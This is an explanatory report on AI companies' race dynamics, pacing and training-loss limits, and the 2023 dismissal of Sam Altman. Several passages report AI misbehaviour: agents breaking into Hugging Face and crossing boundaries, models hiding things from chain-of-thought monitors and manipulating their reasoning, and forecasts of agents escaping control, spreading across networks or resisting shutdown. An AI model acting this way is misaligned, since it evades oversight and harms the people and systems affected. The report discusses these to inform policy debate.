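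Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly but that its record justifies the strategy overall, since it has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also denies that the race to the top means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. In a footnote he adds that the strategy works to some extent even for a company that isn't leading. That helps the case for founding Anthropic but weakens the case for pushing ahead of everyone else, because a company in second or third place would have some of the influence while speeding up the field less.

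### We are more careful than our rivals

Anthropic is more careful than some other AI companies. In its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic and OpenAI are closer, and the institute ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI uses a wider range of tests.

Zarkesh worries about what believing this premise does to people. He left Anthropic in the late summer of 2026 and published his letter on November 26. It describes a pattern one could call competitive altruism. People who think their company is more likely than others to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to compromise on safety when caution would mean losing the lead. They also have a reason to keep thinking badly of their rivals, above all Altman and OpenAI, because their own speed is harder to defend if they see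 the competition more charitably. As rivals came to share Anthropic's worries about AI, Zarkesh found it painful to consider that work he was proud of might have done harm.

Zarkesh thinks this distrust has made it harder for companies and countries to cooperate. His example is OpenAI's decision in November to publish how well its base models predict text, which is among the industry's most closely guarded information. He calls it "a true olive branch", though he allows that OpenAI may also want AI limits based on this measure because they would suit the company. Amodei's essay gave the disclosure a single sentence, which Zarkesh considered dismissive. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) relays his conclusion that it is hard to lead by example once you have alienated the people you hoped to influence.

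The letter is one person's testimony, and some of the evidence in it favours Anthropic. Zarkesh says the company rarely makes decisions that might put its lead at risk. But he also credits it with letting outside evaluators work inside the company, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capability researchers to safety. Those decisions might also have put its lead at risk, though they came late.

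His remark about rivals coming to share Anthropic's worries fits the views of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who has called racing towards recursive self-improvement risky and favours both voluntary slowing and binding rules (Fortune, 2026). If Anthropic helped to shape those views, the race to the top is working. But the more it works, the less Anthropic differs from its rivals, and the less the world gains from having Anthropic in front.

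The Center for AI Safety organised a harsher attack, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which came out on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to be first to build the self-improving AI it warns about. They also accuse it of using its safety reputation to court investors and staff while it weakened its pledges and lobbied for rules that suited it. The organisers add that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*). Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, sees the danger in "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", a view close to Zarkesh's.

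More than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They include Soares and Irving, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationist movement. People who disagree this much can sign the same three sentences for different reasons, so the number of signatures is better evidence of distrust than of agreement with any one charge.

The statement also says little about how Anthropic compares with its rivals. Its introduction accepts that other companies are racing too, but singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic "portrays itself as an AI safety company". A defender could agree that Anthropic isn't safe and still argue that it is safer than the alternatives, which is all the founding argument requires. Amodei argues this in an essay from the same month, writing that a company run on Anthropic's principles could leave the world with less risk than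 if the company did not exist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks that a company can be the best available and still "insufficient to meet the moment". Investors and employees may well take "safety company" to mean more than "safer than xAI", so the signatories have a fair complaint about the label.

### We remove more risk than we add

An illustrative calculation shows what this premise requires. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that if only the rivals build powerful AI, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent. A new company would build it with a risk of 10 per cent, and the probability that it is leading when it matters is 0.3. The overall risk with the new company in the race is then

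0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17%.

So entering the race lowers the risk by three percentage points, from 20 per cent to 17. But another competitor also makes every company move faster, which leaves less time for safety work whoever wins. If the faster pace multiplies the remaining risk by more than about 1.18, the total rises above 20 per cent again, and the world would have been safer without the new company.

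The table shows how that threshold moves when the newcomer changes its rivals' behaviour, or has misjudged itself.

| Case | Risk before acceleration | Rise in risk at which entry stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals stay at 20%, newcomer at 10% | 17.0% | 18% |
| Safety practices spread and rivals fall to 18% | 15.6% | 28% |
| Safety practices spread further and rivals fall to 16% | 14.2% | 41% |
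| Competition makes rivals cut corners and they rise to 22% | 18.4% | 9% |
| Newcomer's own risk turns out to be 17% | 19.1% | 5% |

Rivals win 70 per cent of the time in this example, so small changes in their behaviour have a large effect on the overall risk. If the newcomer never led but cut the risk from its rivals to 18 per cent, entry would still help as long as acceleration raised the risk by less than 11 per cent. Much of Amodei's case therefore depends on the race to the top, and the case would fail if Anthropic's main effect on OpenAI and Google were to speed them up.

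The calculation assumes that somebody will build the technology. Suppose instead that, without the newcomer, the rivals would have a one-in-five chance of agreeing to stop, and that stopping would remove the danger. The risk without the newcomer would then be 16 per cent. If the newcomer's arrival ruined the chance of an agreement, it would do harm even if it did not speed up development.

Nobody knows how much Anthropic has affected the pace of AI development or the risk from it. Zarkesh believes that the company has sped up the race significantly by advancing the frontier itself, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers, who can train their own models on Claude's answers. Even if powerful AI arrives a year earlier as a result, the extra risk can't be calculated from that alone. It depends on what safety researchers would have done with the year, and some alignment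 research needs strong models to study.

### The same argument at several companies

People have acted on versions of the founding argument more than once. OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of Google, and Anthropic out of distrust of OpenAI's leaders. In 2023 Musk founded xAI as an alternative to both OpenAI and Google.

Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. He fits the pattern less well because he said when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely. His new company planned to sell nothing until it had a safe superintelligence, which would protect it from the commercial pressure that had changed OpenAI. This plan would also give up most of the influence Amodei wants, because a company without products has no customers to help it put pressure on rivals. Safe Superintelligence, too, intended to advance capabilities as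 fast as it could, as long as safety stayed ahead.

None of these foundings led a competitor to stop developing AI. Google continued after OpenAI was founded, and OpenAI continued after Anthropic was. The founders' belief that they would be careful has also held up poorly. Within about five years of OpenAI's launch, some of its senior staff distrusted its leaders enough to start a rival. The Future of Life Institute now gives xAI a failing grade. Anthropic has done better, but some former employees and former admirers now criticize it much as its founders once criticized OpenAI.

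With the illustrative numbers, a succession of companies like this is harmful only if the newcomers lose their extra caution. Suppose three companies enter in turn, each expecting to have a risk of 10 per cent, and each raises the overall risk by a tenth through acceleration. If all three end up no safer than their rivals, only the effect of the acceleration remains, and the risk rises from 20 per cent to 20% × 1.1³, or about 27 per cent. If they stay careful, the risk falls with each new company.

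A kinder reading of the history is that without OpenAI and Anthropic, Google might have reached AGI more slowly, but there would have been no other company to compare it to, and employees who objected to its choices would have had nowhere else to go. Ellen's critics add that when safety-minded people refuse to work at these companies, less concerned people take the jobs, and the companies gradually adopt those people's views.

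### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, offers a mathematical explanation of why a careful founder might end up behaving like everyone else. In the model, teams cut precautions because precautions slow them down, not because anyone is careless by temperament.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins the race. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so disaster is certain at *s* = 0 and impossible at *s* = 1. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than cutting corners does.

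A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". The team doesn't mind who wins safely if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its precaution by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ, and winning is worth *es* more to it than seeing a rival win. In return its own AI becomes more dangerous by *d*, which matters only if it wins, and the chance of that is 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

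*s* = μ/(*ne*),

or at *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than that. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams are both perfectly safe. A third, identical team lowers everyone's precaution to two thirds, and the chance of disaster goes from zero to one in three. If enmity then falls to 0.5, all three teams become safe again.

The result changes when every team can see every other team's capability. The leader can then take only as much precaution as its lead allows, *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is the gap to the second team and *e* is the level of enmity. With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent, and at half the enmity it is 40 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, and were surprised to find that more information can too. A close race is especially dangerous when everyone knows it is close. CA23 expects Anthropic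 to end up with a lead of less than a month.

In the model's terms, Zarkesh's complaint is that his former colleagues' enmity is too high, and the model supports his view that distrust is itself a danger. It gives less support to his enthusiasm for OpenAI's disclosure, because teams in the model race harder when they learn how capable their rivals are. But those teams cannot negotiate. Real companies could agree on a pace and use the same information to check that everyone is keeping to it, as Zarkesh hopes.

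The model makes several other assumptions that bear on Anthropic's case. It assumes that one team wins everything and that this team's precautions alone determine the outcome. It also assumes that all teams are equally good at safety and equally hostile to each other, that precautions always slow a team down, and that teams never adopt each other's safety techniques. Amodei disputes the last two assumptions because he thinks that responsible practices attract staff and customers and that rivals copy them. If he is right, the model exaggerates the harm a new team does. But the model also leaves out the acceleration that Amodei concedes, because adding a team in the model doesn't make the race end any sooner.

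## The arguments over how fast to go

Some critics want AI companies to pause, which means they would stop training more capable models for a time or until a condition is met. Others want pacing, which would let capabilities keep advancing, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. By December 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both supported pacing and opposed a pause, though they disagreed about what to limit.

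### What a delay costs

One argument for moving faster is that if AI will save lives, delaying it means that some people will die who could have been saved. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Altman envisions in *Our principles* (2026) widespread flourishing at a level that is hard to imagine today.

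The deaths AI could prevent are a reason to hurry only if a delay would not make people much safer. About 60 million people die each year. As a rough illustration, if AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 6 million more deaths. If a disaster would kill all 8 billion humans, the delay would still save lives on average as long as it lowered the chance of disaster by more than 0.075 percentage points. If the disaster would kill 100 million, the delay would have to lower the chance by more than six points, which is a large reduction for one year. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the risk of extinction above 10 per cent, so on these numbers he should accept the delay if it removed even a hundredth of that risk, while someone who expects nothing worse than a bad cyberattack should not.

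The argument also assumes that slowing frontier AI development would slow medical progress, but new drugs have to go through trials however capable the AI that designed them, and hospitals can keep finding uses for existing models. The companies also don't aim their research mainly at cures. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research by concentrating on it, but it prioritizes automating AI research and alignment research.

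### Learning from use and from stronger models

Iterative deployment means releasing successively stronger models so that society and developers can learn from each. The case for it is that laboratory tests miss things. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave a limited internal group access to a model that could work alone for long periods, and that the model failed in ways earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's alignment and its monitoring, and restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do.

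That is good evidence for learning from use, but it does little to support moving faster. The use was internal, and OpenAI learned from it by stopping. Iterative deployment works only if developers have time between models to fix the problems they find and the failures are mild enough to recover from.

A related argument is that safety researchers need strong models to work on. Pachocki gives two examples of safety methods that grew out of general progress. One is training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which was essential for the first AI assistants. The other is reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, to see whether it is planning something it shouldn't. Researchers could not do that until models reasoned in writing.

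This argument has no stopping point, because there will always be a stronger model to study. Stronger models can also be harder to study. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring. Its models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise those messages, which gives the models a reason to hide things. The models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and much more capable when they don't write any reasoning down.

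### Whether slowing leads to a jump later

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued in 2023 that reaching AGI sooner could mean a more gradual transition, because less unused computing power would have built up by then. If the computing power available for the largest training run tripled every year while a rule held runs at today's size for two years, the first run after the rule ended could be nine times larger. People would then have to adjust all at once to advances that would otherwise have been spread over several releases.

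Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays a warning from Anthropic that companies under a limit on one stage of training could also use the time to develop better training methods.

The jump depends a good deal on how the limit works. A government could raise the limit in small steps, or it could limit the computing power that companies spend on research, so that they also find new methods more slowly. It could not easily stop chips from piling up. But continuing at full speed doesn't guarantee smooth progress either. By one measure, OpenAI's models have improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, though no limit had ended.

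### Defence against other AI

Pachocki thinks the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other people's AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and defenders have a short time to use the best ones to secure critical infrastructure before attackers have anything as good. Later they may need aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time and guard against engineered pathogens.

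A model that is better at defence is also more dangerous as an attacker if somebody steals it or it misbehaves. The need for defence is a better reason to give defenders early access to existing models, as OpenAI did with Astra, than to train the next one. Pachocki himself warns that this need must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

### Errors that nobody can undo

Engineers usually learn from failures, but people who want caution think AI could fail in a way that leaves nobody able to correct it. They reason that a system may act against its developers' wishes, that a capable enough system could prevent them from shutting it down, and that nobody knows in advance how capable it would have to be. In an essay that Axios summarised, Dean Ball of OpenAI described how agents outside human control could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks.

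OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in summer 2026, but nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. An optimist could take this as evidence that AI failures start small. Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He wrote in September 2026 that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months it might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That forecast could prove wrong by autumn 2027. Even if it does, starting small helps only if developers fix the cause of a failure before they build something stronger.

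Delay causes irreversible harm too, to those who die while waiting for a cure. But a company can end a delay whenever it likes.

### Oversight and self-improvement

Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple training step an enormous number of times and get a system that nobody fully understands. They have two main ways to align it, and he sees problems with both. The first is to reward good behaviour during training, but the model then has to apply what it learned to situations it didn't meet in training. For example, the agents in the Hugging Face incident respected one boundary they had learned and crossed others. The second is to use training data that makes the model think in an aligned way from the start. Later training on very hard tasks can undo this, as the model learns to distort its good reasoning to get the task done.

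Alignment is also improving. Pachocki says Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If alignment improved as fast as capability, there would be less reason to slow down. He fears that alignment may not keep up, and no one has a reliable way to compare the two rates.

Recursive self-improvement makes the problem more urgent because it leaves less time between models. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Some of its teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with problems because agents did most of that work. But when agents succeeded at a job lasting four to eight hours, a person had usually stepped in at least once, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning. OpenAI's research was therefore far from fully automated, but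 the argument for caution doesn't require full automation, since safety teams run out of time as soon as new models arrive faster than they can test them.

### Companies as judges of their own safety

A company that makes money from its models also decides whether they are safe enough to train and sell. The evidence is often unclear. Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. When results are open to more than one interpretation, people who need revenue will tend to prefer the reassuring one. Amodei writes that commercial incentives can start a "race to the bottom".

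One reply is that executives do sometimes accept losses. Altman said in September that OpenAI's shift towards safety would have a cost and would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). But such a statement is easy to make. Companies can also call for caution out of commercial interest, since a market leader may gain from rules that hold back its competitors. In either case, outsiders should do some of the judging. Pachocki wants to turn the companies' own safety frameworks into "widely mandated safety bars" that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

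### How the leaders changed position

In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and would need something like a global surveillance regime. But they also suggested, well before OpenAI's leaders asked for pacing, that the world might agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year.

Amodei changed his mind more openly. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so looking for alignment problems in them was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He now thinks researchers can learn an enormous amount from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

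He gives two reasons for changing his mind when he did. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident. Milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he thought every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

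Amodei applied the same test in both years, so the change looks principled, but the test is narrow. Governments could have used extra time in 2023 to write laws, train inspectors and start talking to China, none of which required capable agents. Amodei himself now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing.

Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* on September 6, six days before Amodei's essay was in the news. He wrote that OpenAI concentrates on recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but that he was not claiming researchers collectively should greatly speed up AI research. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards. His position is consistent, if uncomfortable, because each company may do best by going fast even when all of them would be better off going slower. This is the usual reason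 for asking for rules that bind everyone.

Altman replied to Amodei straight away, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and saying that this had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) treated the two statements as a joint call to slow down. Altman also had practical reasons to agree, since the incident had happened at his company.

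### Amodei's steps and principles

Amodei's September plan had three steps, which did not have to happen in strict order.

1. Each company gives outside evaluators nearly the access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Altman promised to match it.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

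The second step has a legal problem, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. Amodei wants an American antitrust waiver, but Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that there is nobody in Europe to ask for one.

In Part 2, published on November 30, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the details. A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public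 was unacceptable. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that companies should not escape liability just by obeying the new rules.

The speed limit is the newest part. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a regulator could lengthen the wait. Researchers could study the new model in the meantime and would continue their other work with older ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei argues is enough to stop a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

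How often a company would have to wait depends on what counts as "significantly greater". If each new version was only a little better than the last, it might never have to wait. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group where Lifland works, has modelled the effects of waiting, generously assuming that the wait covers every small improvement and starts in January 2027. In its median estimate, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company always kept to it, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run delays them by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates this effect.

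### A shared limit on training loss

Pachocki made a different proposal in November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants companies to compare their models by pretraining loss. Developers first train a model to predict a very large amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the correct next piece of text a probability *p*, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*. The loss on a whole test set is the average:

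*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ).

Perplexity is e raised to the power *L*, so people also call the loss log-perplexity. A lower number is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right answer a probability of about 37 per cent, GPT-4 about 40 per cent and the mathematical model about 47 per cent. A model in the 0.68 to 0.70 range would give it about 50 per cent.

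Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to the figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Lowering it from 0.76 to 0.70 would take OpenAI almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. The sharp bend may be partly an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

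*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains how companies would use a model's loss to set common limits. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The promise would bind only the companies that made it. They would also need a common test, because OpenAI measured its models on its own code and other companies prepare text differently.

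Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He welcomed the idea but had three objections to using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) describes them.

- Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 yet scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
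- A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

The first objection is serious. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in that time.

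But a limit on loss can still slow progress even if companies can partly get round it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with the same loss, capability rose about half as fast as at the frontier of such models (plausibly 35 to 75 per cent as fast). If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace. Ivanov isn't sure it does, particularly if companies put all their effort into getting round the limit.

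Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed measuring how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. These measures are more directly related to the danger than loss is, but they are harder to reduce to one number that every company would calculate the same way.

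### Altman's answer

On November 30, hours after Amodei published Part 2, Altman and Brockman answered with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they want "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it vastly exceeded human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

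As Reece (2026) writes in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei worries about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry about how much smarter than people it gets. Someone could want limits on both, because a waiting period doesn't cap how capable AI eventually becomes, and a cap still lets companies reach it as fast as they can.

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks the OpenAI essay amounts to saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because the essay sets a condition for going further. But a limit that can always be raised restrains a company only if someone outside the company decides when to raise it. OpenAI suggests using loss as a measure, but loss compares one model with another and can't show how far a model has surpassed people.

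No company says publicly that a safety rule would help it compete, so the last column of this table is a guess based on how each rule would work.

| Proposal | What it measures | Whom it binds | Whom it might favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Whether a company follows its own safety practices | Anthropic and OpenAI by choice; others if Congress acts | Companies that already have large safety teams |
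| Waiting period | Time before a new model can help to build the next | American frontier companies, if Congress acts | Close rivals, who can catch up during the wait |
| Limit on training loss | How well a model predicts text after pretraining | Companies that adopt it | Companies that are good at reinforcement learning |
| Limit relative to people | Not settled; OpenAI suggests loss as a start | Companies that accept a shared standard | Companies with the most customers, once rivals' models are about as capable |

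### Whether China makes slowing impossible

The AI Futures Project thinks none of this is slow enough. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because even with AI's help, nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the project wants an international agreement. Under its plan, the United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, American companies would start again and go as slowly as they could without losing.

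The US government's position, as Bessent put it, is that it cannot pause because China would not. This is a reasonable objection to stopping alone for years, but a weaker one to the AI Futures plan, which is meant to test whether China would slow down if the United States did. It is also a weak objection to a wait of 60 to 90 days, unless the American lead is so short that a few months would erase it.

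Amodei agrees with part of Bessent's case. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and he supports tighter controls on chip exports to preserve its lead. With those controls, the lead might be long enough if he is right that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but no plausible lead would be long enough if Lifland is right about how much time alignment needs.

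An agreement would also need a way to check that both countries were keeping it. Altman and his co-authors raised this difficulty in 2023. In September 2026 the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small start that commits neither country to slowing down.

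## Control of the board: the dismissal and return of Sam Altman

Formal control of a company belongs to whoever can appoint its directors, dismiss its chief executive or veto its decisions. Practical power belongs to people who can withhold something the company needs and can't quickly replace, usually money, computing or labour. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its formal control to dismiss Sam Altman. The people with practical power wanted him back, and he returned within five days.

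When OpenAI set up its capped-profit company, it left the original non-profit in charge so that the directors could put the mission ahead of investors. In announcing Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) called the non-profit "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". The board could dismiss the chief executive, and its independent directors held no equity. Neither Microsoft nor the staff could appoint a director.

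Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The three outsiders needed a fourth vote for a majority, and Sutskever provided it.

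### Five days in November

- **Friday, November 17.** The board dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as president. He resigned the same day. Jakub Pachocki, then director of research, and two colleagues also left, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).
- **The weekend, November 18 and 19.** Murati tried to rehire Altman, and on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear. Late that night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there.
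- **Monday, November 20.** Some 700 employees, nearly the whole company, threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever signed their letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
- **Tuesday, November 21.** The two sides agreed on Altman's return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. D'Angelo was the only old director to stay, Fortune (2023) reported.

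The directors got two concessions in return: Altman came back without his seat on the board, and the new board commissioned an inquiry into what had happened. He regained the seat in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale finished the inquiry.

### Why the directors dismissed him

People have blamed the dismissal on a dispute over safety and speed, on a loss of trust in Altman's honesty, and on a conflict among OpenAI's managers. The evidence is strongest for the loss of trust.

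The only reason the board gave at the time for dismissing Altman was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which made it harder for them to do their job. Toner gave much the same account in video testimony for the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. Fortune (2026) reported her as saying that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight.

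Toner took part in the decision, so she knew what the directors had discussed. She also had reason to defend the decision, and there was earlier tension between her and Altman. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea.

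WilmerHale, which had much better access than any outsider, reached the same conclusion as Toner. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, according to a summary OpenAI published. They found that the relationship between Altman and the board had broken down. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reported their finding that the decision to dismiss him did not come from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

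When the review began, OpenAI (2023) announced that Taylor and Summers would oversee it. Both owed their seats to the settlement that had brought Altman back, and the company had an obvious interest in closing the matter. OpenAI never published the full report. Even so, the lawyers concluded that the old board had acted in good faith, as Taylor told reporters in a call described in OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

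Sutskever made the most detailed accusations, in a 52-page memo for the three outside directors. On the first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo by disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) quotes his testimony that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, so sudden alarm over a new model probably wasn't the cause.

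Sutskever knew Altman well, but much of the memo was second-hand. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, sworn testimony from October 2025, he said that most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. She had also told him she had heard from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, that Altman had been forced out of Y Combinator for similar behaviour. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He said he had fully believed Murati but had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. The memo and Murati's testimony therefore can't count as two independent sources.

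Murati had first-hand knowledge because she worked directly under Altman. In testimony played to the jury in May 2026, she accused him of "creating chaos" and of telling different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). By then she ran a rival AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. But she had campaigned for Altman's return in 2023, which makes it harder to attribute her criticism to an old grudge. She said she had backed him because she thought OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart (Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*).

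Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. The lawyers had more reason to ask about his dishonesty than about what he had done well or whether his colleagues had managed him fairly.

Much of what Murati and Sutskever described is ordinary management conflict. A board might dismiss a chief executive for playing his managers off against each other, even if he never misled the directors. At OpenAI, the senior managers' complaints also gave the directors reason to doubt what Altman was telling them. The conflict explains where the evidence came from and why Sutskever, an insider, voted with the outside directors, but the board's stated objection was to how Altman dealt with the board.

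### Whether it was about safety

Shear denied that the two sides had differed over AI risk. He arrived after the dismissal and knew only what people told him. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that he threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, so he may not have heard much. But he favours slowing AI down, so he would have had little reason to cover up a dispute about safety.

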